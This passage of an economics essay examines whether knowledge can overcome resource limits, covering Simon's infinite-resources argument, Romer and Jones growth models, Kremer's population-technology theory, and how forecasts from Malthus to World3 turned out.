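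Simon answered this kind of objection with the example of someone who jumps off the Eiffel Tower and enjoys the first few seconds. That person should not extrapolate, because everybody knows the ground is there, but he argued that nobody has comparable advance evidence of a sudden break in natural resources. Asking for such evidence is reasonable for minerals, where people have often predicted a break that did not come. Simon was less confident about pollution, where there is usually no price to serve as a warning, and he conceded that one could doubt whether societies had yet developed reliable ways of handling it.

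### Does "not countable" mean "not finite"?

The argument so far supports the conclusion that the usable supply of resources depends on knowledge and can grow when knowledge grows. Simon made the much stronger claim that the supply has no limit. He compared it to a one-inch line, which contains infinitely many points that nobody can count. "Similarly", he wrote in 1981, the copper that will ever be available "is not finite", because there is no way, even in principle, to count it. People may reuse copper, replace it with other materials, or get it from beyond the Earth.

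Herman Daly attacked this step in a 1982 review, which McDonagh reprints in *A Reply to Herman Daly's criticism of Julian Simon's The Ultimate Resource*. Daly wrote that seven gallons of oil in seven cans are finite, and that pouring one can into each of the seven seas would make the gallons impossible to count but not infinite. He also thought Simon had confused endless division with endless extent, since a one-inch line is still an inch long however many points it contains. Partridge adds the simpler counterexample that people are mortal even though they do not know when they will die.

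McDonagh replies that Simon was never talking about tonnes of copper. People can weigh copper, but they can't add up all the uses anyone will ever find for it, and those uses are what matter to an economy. McDonagh reads Simon correctly, because Simon says in the Cato Institute's *Natural Resources Aren't Finite* that the number of copper atoms in the Earth's crust is not a useful economic definition of copper. He was concerned with the total service people could get from it.

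The reply makes Simon's position coherent, but it does not support the strong claim. A limited number of tonnes can provide unlimited total service only if the service from each tonne, including every reuse, can rise without limit. Nobody can list the future uses of copper, but this shows only that the limit is unknown. Simon's example of the inch does not support the claim either, because in it infinitely many things add up to a finite length.

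Bradley argues, more practically, that economists should treat a mineral like any manufactured good, since nobody can know the physical or technological limits on producing it. This is sensible advice for a mining company planning the next twenty years, but a poor guide to the next thousand years, because an unknown limit could as easily be close as far away.

*The Metaphysics of Scarcity* (Percival 1996) defends the view that resources are infinite and is unusually clear about what that means. Percival defines an optimist as someone who believes that for every increase in scarcity, at least one invention or discovery will more than make up for it. A pessimist believes that scarcity will eventually rise and never fall again. Percival grants that no observation could refute either belief on its own, because the optimist can always say that the invention is still coming, and the pessimist that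 the permanent rise has not yet happened. Evidence can decide between them only when they commit themselves to dates, prices or particular materials.

Zimmermann wrote that people and their culture largely decide how much of the physical world becomes available, but that "nature sets outer limits". He worried about how fast Americans were pumping oil and gas, and wanted the government to conserve nonrenewable resources. Bradley regards this as a failure to follow the theory to its conclusion. But someone can consistently believe both that knowledge turned oil into a resource and that people can burn it faster than they learn to replace it.

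### Spaceship Earth

Simon had another argument for unlimited supply, which does not depend on the meaning of "finite". In a passage quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2018), he traces the whole dispute to whether people think in "closed-system or open-system terms". The best-known picture of a closed system comes from a 1966 address by the economist Kenneth Boulding. He contrasted a "cowboy" economy, which treats land and materials as endless, with a "spaceman" economy, whose members live on fixed stores and have to recycle everything.

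The Oxford physicist David Deutsch rejects this picture in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Nobody stocked the Earth for people the way builders stock a spaceship for its crew. Deutsch points out that a person without clothes, fire or shelter would die in an ordinary English winter. Most of what keeps people alive is therefore something earlier people worked out how to make. The Earth also isn't sealed. Sunlight reaches it constantly, and Human Progress notes in a summary of the book that asteroids contain metals and water.

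Deutsch's main argument is more abstract. He holds that people can bring about any physical change that no law of nature forbids, once they have the right knowledge. He reasons that anything that always prevented a change, whatever people knew, would itself be a law of nature. So if no law forbids turning seawater into drinking water, or rock into metal, people need only the right knowledge to do it.

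This is a better argument than the one about the inch, because it defines exactly what would count as a limit. But it does not show that growth can continue for ever, since the laws of nature might prevent that, and it does not address cost or timing. The Earth exchanges energy with space but almost no matter. Perhaps tens of thousands of tonnes of dust and rock arrive each year, whereas mines produced 23 million tonnes of copper alone in 2025. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission brought back about 120 grams of an asteroid in 2023 and cost more than $1 billion. No law of nature prevents people from mining asteroids, but for now this adds nothing to the usable supply of metal. Deutsch does not promise that solutions will arrive in time, and says that societies have perished because they failed to find the knowledge they needed.

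### From new resources to endless growth

Even if knowledge creates resources, an optimist needs several more premises to conclude that growth can continue forever, and any of them could be false.

People would have to be able to replace or keep reusing every input they can't do without. Simon relied here on a 1976 article by the physicist Alvin Weinberg and his colleague H. E. Goeller, which he quotes in *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong?*. They argued that society could live on nearly inexhaustible materials such as iron, aluminium, glass and cement, except for fossil fuels, phosphorus and a few trace elements in farming. Phosphorus is harder to replace than copper because plants need the element itself. Chemists could not take it from the air, as Haber did with nitrogen, because the air contains almost none. Farmers can stretch the supply by wasting less and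 recovering phosphorus from sewage. Daly adds that Goeller and Weinberg described a world in which population had stopped growing at 2.5 times its 1970s level, and energy use at 12 times. Their article is therefore evidence that people could live well for a very long time, but it doesn't show that their economy could always expand.

Improvements would also have to stay large. If the amount of material in use stops rising, output per person can grow by 2% a year only if the value people get from each tonne grows at least that fast. Invention could continue forever without achieving this. Suppose one century's discoveries add 100% to the original value of a tonne, the next century's add 50%, then 25%, and so on. A tonne would never become more than three times as valuable as it was at the start.

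People would also have to keep making the discoveries, fast enough and at a cost they could afford. Simon thought this would get easier because "the more we discover, the more we are able to discover", in a line Bradley quotes. The discovery of fission made the power reactor possible, and cheap electricity did the same for aluminium. But each discovery could instead take more work than the last, because people may make the easiest ones first, just as miners take the easiest coal first.

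## The theory that ideas drive growth

Economists use an equation in which a number, φ, measures how much past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a steady rate for ever. If φ is less than 1, growth fades unless research effort keeps rising.

The theory grew out of the work of the American economist Robert Solow, who showed in 1956 that a country can't keep getting richer per person just by accumulating capital, meaning machines and buildings. The first computer on an accountant's desk saves hours of work, but a second one saves very little. Lasting growth in Solow's model therefore requires technology to keep improving, and he assumed that it did without explaining why.

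### Doubling objects and doubling ideas

In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) offered an explanation based on nonrivalry. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineers' time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer mistakenly wrote "2 trillion megabytes" instead of 2 trillion bytes.) To double its output, the firm builds an identical factory and hires another 100 workers, but it doesn't have to design the drive again.

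Suppose the firm had spent 20,000 hours on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory and workers could make. Two factories would produce 6 million megabytes. The firm would have doubled every input, including design time, and tripled its output.

In the notation of the production function Y = F(A, X), this becomes

F(A, 2X) = 2Y

F(2A, 2X) > 2Y

The first line describes constant returns to scale. It holds because a firm can copy what it already does, using the same ideas in both places. The second describes increasing returns, and it holds as long as the additional knowledge is useful.

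With increasing returns, output per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person. If the number of office workers doubles, their employers need twice as many computers to keep everyone equally well equipped. But the code for the first spreadsheet program, an example Jones uses, can serve any number of workers.

Doubling output without better ideas requires twice as much of every physical input, including land and copper. Romer points out that this logic holds even if some inputs can't be doubled in practice. But a country that can double its workers and machines and not its land will get less than twice the output, so it needs better ideas to reach double.

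### Who pays for an idea

Suppose each disk drive costs $100 to make, counting wages and the factory, and the design cost $500,000. If any firm could copy the design, competition would push the price down to $100, the marginal cost (the cost of making one more drive). Sales would then cover wages and the factory but not the design, and a firm that foresaw this would never have hired the engineers. At a price of $110, the firm recovers the design cost in six months.

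The same problem arises throughout an economy. When there are constant returns to objects, paying workers and the owners of machines and land what the last unit of each input adds to output uses up all output and leaves nothing to pay inventors. The market can therefore reward invention only if some sellers charge more than marginal cost. Otherwise inventors must rely on public money or work for reasons other than profit.

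A patent lets an inventor charge the higher price by keeping competitors out. Competitors may not make the patented product, but they are free to study the patent and learn from it, so Romer calls such ideas partially excludable. Inventors receive nothing for what others learn from them, so firms may do too little research. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, reports a 1998 estimate that society's return on research is well above the return to whoever pays for it.

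Patents also let sellers charge more than marginal cost, which shuts out people who could have paid for a drug's ingredients but not for its patent. Jones describes a proposal for governments to buy the patents on particular drugs and let anyone make them.

This adds a condition to Simon's argument that high prices lead to new resources. A high copper price rewards someone who finds a new deposit, because the finder can own the mine. It rewards someone who discovers a better way of processing ore only if that person can keep part of the gain.

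### Romer's equation and the record of research

Romer assumed that technology grows according to

dA/dt = δHA

In the equation dA/dt = δHA, A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the new technology produced per year, and δ is a constant. H is the human capital (schooling and training) employed in research, which one can think of as the number of researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δH. If a million researchers raise technology by 2% a year, two million raise it by 4% a year, for as long as they keep working. Any policy that permanently moves more people into research therefore makes growth permanently faster.

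Including A on the right-hand side is reasonable because an engineer today may have no more years of schooling than one a century ago, but can build on the solutions engineers have found since. Romer went further and assumed that a researcher's output rises in proportion to existing knowledge. He acknowledged that this made unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose it partly because it simplified the mathematics and partly because he saw no recent evidence that research opportunities were diminishing.

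Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics with Nordhaus, the critic of World3, who won it for bringing climate change into models of long-run growth. By then economists had found a serious problem with Romer's equation. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that it did not fit the history of industrialised countries. Between 1950 and 1993 the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain rose more than eightfold. Under Romer's equation, an eightfold rise would increase growth from 2% a year to 16%. But according to Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, American output per person grew by 2.20% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and by 1.74% a year after 1970.

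Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, suggested that the equation could still hold if growth had stayed flat because of temporary events, errors in measuring technology, or a rival input that had replaced invention as the main constraint. The last possibility would fit the view that resources limit growth. But over four decades, any of these would have had to offset almost exactly the effect of an eightfold rise in the number of researchers.

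### Growth that needs ever more research

Jones's solution was to let the data decide how strongly past ideas affect new ones:

dA/dt = θL^λ A^φ

L is now research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually between 0 and 1 and accounts for duplicated research, which Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes effect" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers yields only 68% more new ideas a year.

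The exponent φ measures the net effect of old ideas on the search for new ones. Old ideas help researchers find new ones, as calculus helps engineers, but earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas. The exponent is positive if the first effect is larger and negative if the second is larger. Romer's equation is the case in which λ and φ both equal 1.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

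g = θL^λ / A^(1−φ)

This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If research effort grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1−φ)g. Setting these equal gives the long-run growth rate:

g = λn/(1−φ)

Suppose λ is 0.75, φ is −0.5 and research effort grows by 4% a year. Technology then grows by 0.75 × 4% / 1.5, or 2% a year. If the growth of research effort drops to 1% a year, technology growth eventually falls to 0.5%.

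In semi-endogenous growth theory, ideas come from people who choose to do research, but growth lasts only while research effort keeps rising. The share of people doing research can't exceed 100%, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Nordhaus derived a similar link between income growth and population growth in 1969 and called it a "peculiar result".

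The table shows how much the results depend on φ. In each row, λ is 1 and technology initially grows by 2% a year. The middle columns show what happens over the next century if research effort stops growing.

| φ | Growth in research effort needed to keep technology growing at 2% | Technology after 100 years of constant effort (start = 1) | Growth rate by then | Eventual effect of doubling research effort once |
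|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 7.4 | 2% | Growth twice as fast for ever |
| 0.5 | 1% | 4 | 1% | Technology 4 times as high |
| 0 | 2% | 3 | 0.7% | Technology twice as high |
| −1 | 4% | 2.2 | 0.4% | Technology 1.4 times as high |

With φ below 1, technology still improves every year if research effort stays constant, but by a shrinking percentage. A research subsidy speeds up growth for a while and leaves people richer than they would otherwise have been, but it does not change the long-run growth rate.

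Past growth may be a poor guide to the future. Jones calculated that about 80% of American growth after the Second World War came from more education and a larger share of workers in research across the advanced economies. Only about 20% came from rising population in the countries that produce ideas. Education and the research share cannot rise for ever, but they may still rise a long way, since researchers are a small share of workers and China and India are training many more of them.

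A rival solution keeps φ at 1. *Growth Without Scale Effects* is one of several papers that explain the flat growth rate by changes in what researchers work on. A larger economy makes more kinds of products, so researchers spread out across more of them, and each product improves no faster than before. In these models, increasing the share of people who work in research still raises the growth rate permanently.

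Jones objects that this works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to population. If it grows more slowly, a rising population again makes growth accelerate without limit. If it grows faster, the share of people in research stops affecting long-run growth. The postwar record is also hard to reconcile with these models, because the share of workers in research rose greatly and growth did not. Economists later measured research productivity directly, industry by industry, to see whether ideas were getting harder to find.

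### Creative destruction and useful knowledge

New products in Romer's model never make old ones obsolete. In a model that Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published in 1992, by contrast, each innovation is a better or cheaper version of an existing product and takes over its market until someone improves on it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had called this process "creative destruction".

Firms have two reasons to misjudge how much research is worth doing. Suppose a drug earns its maker $10 million a year, and a rival could earn $11 million with a slightly better one. Most of the rival's $11 million would come from the first maker's sales, so the rival may spend more on research than the improvement is worth. But the rival also knows that a still better drug will one day take its market, and it ignores the benefit to whoever invents that drug, so it may instead spend too little. Theory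 alone can't show whether firms do too much research or too little, but the estimates that Jones reports suggest too little.

Creative destruction also gives established firms a reason to resist new ideas. Chile's nitrate companies lost their market to synthetic ammonia but had no power over the German chemists who developed it. But a company that can influence its own government may be able to delay a competitor.

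Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. The other half went to Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who studies why sustained growth began when it did. People had made important inventions for thousands of years, but each wave of progress petered out. Mokyr explains this by distinguishing knowledge of how to do something from knowledge of why it works.

Farmers knew for centuries that clover restored depleted soil, but they could not look for a substitute because they did not know why it worked. After nineteenth-century chemists established that crops need nitrogen in a form they can absorb, Crookes could identify what the world would run short of, and Haber knew what he had to make. In Mokyr's account, science and craft began to advance each other in this way in eighteenth-century Europe. Growth also needed mechanics skilled enough to build what inventors imagined,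 and a society willing to let new methods ruin old trades.

Mokyr's account offers a reason why φ in Jones's equation might have risen, since past ideas help inventors much more when people understand why they work. His evidence is historical, and it's hard to measure how much of this understanding a society had in 1700. Other historians give more of the credit to coal. Lemoine (2025), in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, lists Mokyr among those who think energy was not critical to growth, and suggests a compromise in which some other factor drove growth but coal made this possible.

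### How population produces ideas

If people produce ideas, and ideas are nonrival, a larger population should make faster progress. Kremer tested this prediction over a million years of history by combining it with Malthus's theory of population.

In the Malthusian valley with 100 people, a plough twice as good eventually led to four times as many people, each as poor as before. Kremer adds that there are now four times as many potential inventors. If 100 people take 1,000 years to come up with the next improvement, 400 people take 250. That improvement again increases the population, which shortens the wait for the next one.

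In the Malthusian model, population grows 1/b times as fast as technology. Kremer assumes that each person has a fixed chance of inventing something, which makes the growth rate of technology proportional to the population, N. Together these assumptions imply that

growth rate of N = cN

where c is a constant. A population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms, which is much faster than exponential growth.

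In Kremer's data, the world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, and the population was growing by 0.0045% a year. By AD 1 there were 170 million people, growing by 0.056%, and in 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2.0%. Over the whole period the population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. The fit between the two is rough, and the prehistoric figures are informed guesses, but few theories predict any such acceleration. The acceleration ended in the 1960s, which Kremer, like Galor and Weil, attributes to richer parents having fewer children.

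This result is not enough to defend Romer's equation. Kremer showed that if φ is 0 and the model includes capital, the population growth rate rises with roughly the 0.9 power of population. The data are much too crude to distinguish that from a directly proportional relationship.

Two quantities that both rise over thousands of years will be correlated whatever the cause, so Kremer also compared separate regions. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa and from one another. People in all these regions were hunter-gatherers at the time. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, the most populous region, had ocean-going ships. The Americas had cities and farming. Australians were still hunter-gatherers, but they had boomerangs and bone tools such as needles, which Tasmanians lacked, as Kremer notes in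 a passage quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*. Flinders Island's population, which had probably been under 500, had died out.

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by population. Collins adds in *More people, more ideas* that the larger regions also supported more people per square kilometre, as we would expect if they had better technology.

Five regions would fall into the predicted order by chance only once in 120 times. But the regions differed in more than size. Eurasia, for example, had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, which would have given it an advantage whatever its population.

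Tasmania may also show that population size matters for remembering ideas as well as for having them. According to Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes*, the island's first settlers had sophisticated tools, but their descendants in the eighteenth century hunted with rocks and crude clubs. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used a mathematical model to argue that the island had too few people to preserve complicated skills.

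A country can use ideas from everywhere, so the number of people contributing to the world's research matters more than the population of any one country. Luxembourg can therefore be far richer than India without contradicting the theory. Studies that allow for this give mixed results. One that Jones cites found that a 10% larger workforce goes with 2% higher output per worker, after adjusting for trade and the quality of institutions. Another found an effect a quarter as large, which could easily be zero.

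Kremer's theory explains the long acceleration better than the Industrial Revolution. China had more people than Europe in 1750, but modern growth began in Britain. Mokyr's account of how people learn and share what they know may help explain why.

### The need for an exact proportion

Technology can grow at a constant percentage rate forever only if some quantity in the economy grows exactly in proportion to itself. In Romer's model that quantity is knowledge, which means that φ, the exponent on existing knowledge in the production of new knowledge, must be exactly 1. Suppose the number of researchers is constant and technology starts out growing by 2% a year. If φ is 0.95, growth slows to 1.8% after a century and 1% after a thousand years. If φ is 1.05, technology becomes infinite after a thousand years. Solow and others objected that a theory of growth should not depend on such a coincidence.

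Jones replies that every theory of steady growth needs an exact proportion somewhere, including Solow's own, which assumes that technology grows at a constant rate. He places the proportion in population growth, where he finds it most believable, because twice as many people with the same habits will have twice as many children. If population grows at a constant rate, research effort can too, and φ can take any value below 1.

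Lemoine notes that other economists, again including Solow, find this contrary to intuition and evidence. The population growth rate in Kremer's data is far from constant. Jones also concedes that proportionality does not guarantee that births will exceed deaths, and a shrinking population would undermine this source of growth.

The criticism undermines any promise of steady growth forever, but it matters less over a century, when φ = 0.95 and φ = 1 give almost the same result. In practice, a larger worry is that φ itself may change. Jones writes that economists have "little reason to believe" that their standard equation for producing ideas is correct. One discovery may open up a whole field, as he thought the decoding of the human genome might. Progress can also stall for decades, as it has in cutting the flight time from New York to San Francisco.

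### Where natural resources fit in

Most of these models leave out natural resources. Romer's inputs are capital, labour, human capital and technology. Jones's simplest model has only labour and ideas. Raw materials appear in Romer's paper mainly as things people use ideas to rearrange. For example, people once used iron oxide as a pigment, and later coated plastic tape with it to record videos. Because such models contain no finite resources, they can explain how ideas could sustain growth if nothing else prevented it, but they can't show that finite resources won't prevent it.

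Kremer's model does include land, and combining it with Jones's equation shows what ideas have to overcome. In the Malthusian equation y = A(T/N)^b, output per person grows at the rate of technology minus b times the growth rate of population. If population and research effort both grow at the rate n, then in the long run

growth rate of y = n × (λ/(1−φ) − b)

More people therefore raise income per person by producing more ideas, which everyone can use, but lower it by crowding the land, which they must share. With the earlier values of 0.75 for λ and −0.5 for φ, the first term in the brackets is 0.5. If b is also 0.5, as in the valley, the two effects cancel and income per person never rises. If b is 0.1, the weight Nordhaus gave to land in his reply to World3, population growth of 1% a year raises income per person by 0.4% a year.

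This result still depends on an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between land and labour. It also assumes that people can use land without depleting it, which is not true of oil.

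## How forecasts of scarcity turned out

Growth theory leaves open whether ideas will come fast enough to offset crowded land and shrinking deposits. People have forecast the outcome since 1798, and enough time has passed to check most of the famous forecasts.

Many of these forecasts describe what will happen if a trend continues. If the trend continues and the shortage never comes, the forecast's failure is evidence that people can overcome limits. The failure is much weaker evidence about limits if the trend stops.

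### Malthus, Jevons and British growth

Malthus estimated Britain's population at 7 million and calculated that, if nothing held it back, it would double every 25 years and reach 112 million in a century, when farms could feed only 35 million. He expected hunger, disease and late marriage to hold the population down to what the land could support, so it would never reach 112 million and most people would stay poor.

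Britain had 37 million people in 1901, close to the number Malthus thought its farms might feed. But average income had roughly doubled since his day, and most of the country's wheat came from abroad. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, credits new crops and farming methods with preventing the catastrophe. They were only part of the reason, because railways and steamships also gave Britain the use of the North American prairies. Bringing in new land can only postpone a shortage. It also explains less of the record for the whole world, where population has grown about eightfold since 1800 while income per person has risen about tenfold.

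Jevons calculated how much coal Britain would need if output kept growing by 3.5% a year.

| Year | Output at 3.5% growth (million tons) | Actual output (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 118 | 117 |
| 1891 | 235 | 185 |
| 1911 | 467 | 272 |
| 1961 | 2,608 | about 190 |

Jevons calculated that if British coal use kept growing at the same rate, the total used by 1970 would pass 100 billion tons. The geologist Edward Hull estimated that miners could reach only about 83 billion. Jevons concluded that growth in coal use would have to slow within a century, and it did. Output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913. By then the United States had overtaken Britain as an industrial power, as Jevons had also expected.

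Jevons was wrong about what would follow the decline of British coal. British income per person is now about five times what it was in 1913, although the country has almost stopped mining coal and closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Miners have raised less than a third of the 83 billion tons that Hull estimated Britain had. Before 1913, output per miner fell as the seams became harder to work, which was the problem Jevons described. After that, the industry's main problem was a lack of customers, as foreign buyers turned to other suppliers, ships switched to oil, and later gas replaced coal in homes. Jevons had considered oil as a substitute and dismissed it as scarcer than coal.

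### The population that was to become infinite

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years remaining halves. Doubling takes about 33 years from 1960 but about 5 from 2016, and the population becomes infinite late in 2026. Kremer's later equation produces almost the same curve.

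| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The last actual figure comes from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The exact day was partly a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date does fall in mid-November, but with a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

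Von Foerster and colleagues thought technology had always managed to feed the growing population and would do so for at least three more generations, so people would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". They also did not expect the population to become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads their paper as a tongue-in-cheek argument that something would have to bring population under control. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family, and called this extraordinarily difficult.

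*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. China and India used compulsion, but in most countries people chose to have smaller families. The forecast failed because the trend it extrapolated stopped, so its failure doesn't show whether the Earth could have supported 27 billion people. It does show that a close fit to past data doesn't make a forecast reliable, since the formula matched two millennia of population estimates to within about 7% but was badly wrong fifty years after its publication.

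### Ehrlich's famines

*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich and Anne Ehrlich, began by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". It forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that the world's death rate would rise substantially.

Famines did kill a few million people in that decade, many of them in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia. War or bad government caused much of this hunger. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, its famine year, than in the surrounding years, but that labourers who had lost their work could not afford it. But the world's death rate fell. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) cites World Bank data in which the rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964.

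The main reason the forecast failed was the Green Revolution, a campaign to bring high-yield wheat and rice to poor countries along with fertiliser, pesticides and irrigation. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had been working on wheat in Mexico since 1944. Traditional wheat grows tall, and when farmers use a lot of fertiliser, the ears become so heavy that the plants fall over. Borlaug crossed it with a short Japanese variety to get a stiff stem that could carry more grain. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, while its population grew by only about 11%. Farmers worldwide now harvest more than twice as much grain per hectare as in 1968 and feed 2.3 times as many people.

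Ehrlich had some grounds for his forecast. Drought had ruined India's harvests in 1965 and 1966, and the United States was shipping a fifth of its wheat there. But Indian farmers harvested a record wheat crop in the spring of 1968, just as his book came out.

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, and people still disagree about his record. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' notice, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, quotes a colleague who credits Ehrlich's vision for the field of sustainability science. In November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that gave *The Population Bomb* one paragraph and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objects that a scientific journal should have dealt seriously with forecasts that turned out to be false. Demsas also points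 out that Ehrlich wanted the United States to supply helicopters and surgical instruments for a coercive sterilisation campaign in India. The Indian government sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, sometimes denying ration cards to people who refused the operation. The government had its own reasons, and the book is not solely to blame, but the episode shows that a false alarm can do serious harm.

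Ehrlich's research on how plants and insects evolve together does not depend on the famine forecast, so a reader can admire the research and reject the forecast. In 2009 Ehrlich defended the book by calling it "way too optimistic", because it had underestimated problems such as climate change. Those problems are real, but they are weak support for the forecast because they are not the famine it predicted for the 1970s. Borlaug offers better support, having said in the 1970 Nobel lecture that the new crops were only a temporary reprieve unless population growth slowed. Population growth did slow, so how long the reprieve would otherwise have lasted is unknown.

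### Hubbert's peak

In 1956 Marion King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast when American oil production would peak. Output starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the area under a graph of annual output is all the oil ever extracted. Hubbert assumed the curve was roughly bell-shaped, so output would peak when half the recoverable oil was gone. If Americans could recover 150 billion barrels in all, the peak would come around 1965, and if they could recover 200 billion, around 1970. A third more oil would delay the peak by only five years, and larger reserves likewise added relatively little to the resource lifetimes in *The Limits to Growth*.

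US oil output peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day and fell to about 5 million by 2008, which made Hubbert's forecast look unusually accurate. Output then rose, passing the 1970 record in 2018 and exceeding 13 million barrels a day in 2024. The United States has now produced more than 200 billion barrels, Hubbert's higher estimate of all the oil it would ever recover.

The new oil came from shale and similar rocks. Geologists had long known it was there, but the rock is so dense that oil barely flows through it. Companies learned to drill down to the layer, turn sideways and follow it for a mile or more, then pump in water and sand at high pressure. The water cracks the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open. Oil at around $100 a barrel gave companies a strong reason to try this. After the price fell by more than half between 2014 and 2016, output dipped but then rose to new records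 with oil still far below $100. Better methods must therefore have lowered the cost. This makes shale stronger evidence for the effect of knowledge than the growth in copper reserves, much of which a higher price could explain.

Hubbert's reasoning still applies to any fixed quantity of oil, and output from a shale well usually falls by more than half in its first year, so American production may well peak again. Hubbert's mistake was to treat the recoverable total as fixed. His forecast for the world was wrong for the same reason. He expected output to peak around 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year, but actual output in 2000 was about twice as high, and it has grown since.

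### What World3 got right

In the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, growth continues into the early decades of this century and collapse comes around the middle of it. Critics often wrongly claim that the book predicted resources would run out and the world economy would collapse by 2000. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, found versions of this claim in a 1972 review by three economists in *The New York Times*, in school materials and in a 2002 report by the United Nations Environment Programme.

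Some critics seem to have taken the book's table of mineral lifetimes as a forecast and read only the column based on known reserves, in which copper runs out in 1991. The column that assumes five times those reserves has copper lasting until 2018. That also proved too pessimistic, partly because copper use rose by a little over 2% a year instead of the 4.6% the table assumed.

Turner, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the book's scenarios: the standard run, one with technical solutions to every problem, and one in which people also stabilise population and industry. The model's builders had adjusted it to match history up to 1970, so only the later years tested it. The standard run matched the data best overall. Its industrial output per person was within 15% of the data in 2000 and its food per person within about 5%. Its population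 was also close, but partly by luck, because birth and death rates both fell faster than the model predicted and the two errors cancelled. Literacy improved much more slowly than the model's measure of health and education services.

Branderhorst repeated the exercise with later data, ten variables and the 2004 version of the model, and published the results in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington. A scenario counted as a match if its level was within 20% of the data and its rate of change within 50%. The technology scenario was the closest match, or tied for closest, on seven variables, the scenario with doubled resources on six, the standard run on four and the stabilised world on three. Growth ends within a few decades in both of the leading scenarios, but only the one with doubled resources ends in collapse.

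Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model to fit eight series of data. They had a computer vary 35 selected parameters one at a time and keep the values that brought the model closest to the data. This cut the overall error by 18% compared with the standard run. In the adjusted model, resource depletion causes a collapse that begins between 2024 and 2030.

The fit does little to support that result. One of the chosen values puts 102% of working-age people in the labour force, which is impossible. Another lengthens the delay before pollution does harm from 20 years to more than 110. The researchers warn against relying on the timing of the peak, and say the model's relationships probably would not hold once a collapse began.

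All three studies have a more basic problem. In World3, as Turner explains, mining and drilling take 5% of industrial capital until about half of all resources are gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter remains. Until that climb begins, depletion hardly affects the model's growing economy, so the model would fit a growing world equally well even if its later part were completely wrong. Simple methods also do well over such periods. World population was rising by about 75 million a year in 1970, and adding 75 million each year would have produced a forecast of 5.9 billion people for 2000, within 4% of the true figure.

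The comparisons are weakest for resources and pollution, the variables that end growth in these scenarios. Branderhorst could not use either to choose between the scenarios, because they had not yet diverged on those variables. Nebel and colleagues tracked resources through yearly changes in fossil fuel use, which measure how fast people burn fuel rather than how much is left. When they started their search with twice the standard stock of resources, it settled on a different stock and fitted the data slightly better. The three studies also disagree on which scenario fits best. Turner chose the standard run, Branderhorst ranked it third, and Nebel and colleagues put it narrowly ahead of the run with doubled resources.

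The data are evidence against the stabilised world scenario, since people have not limited industry or population in the way it requires. Few doubted this, and it does not show whether collapse will follow.

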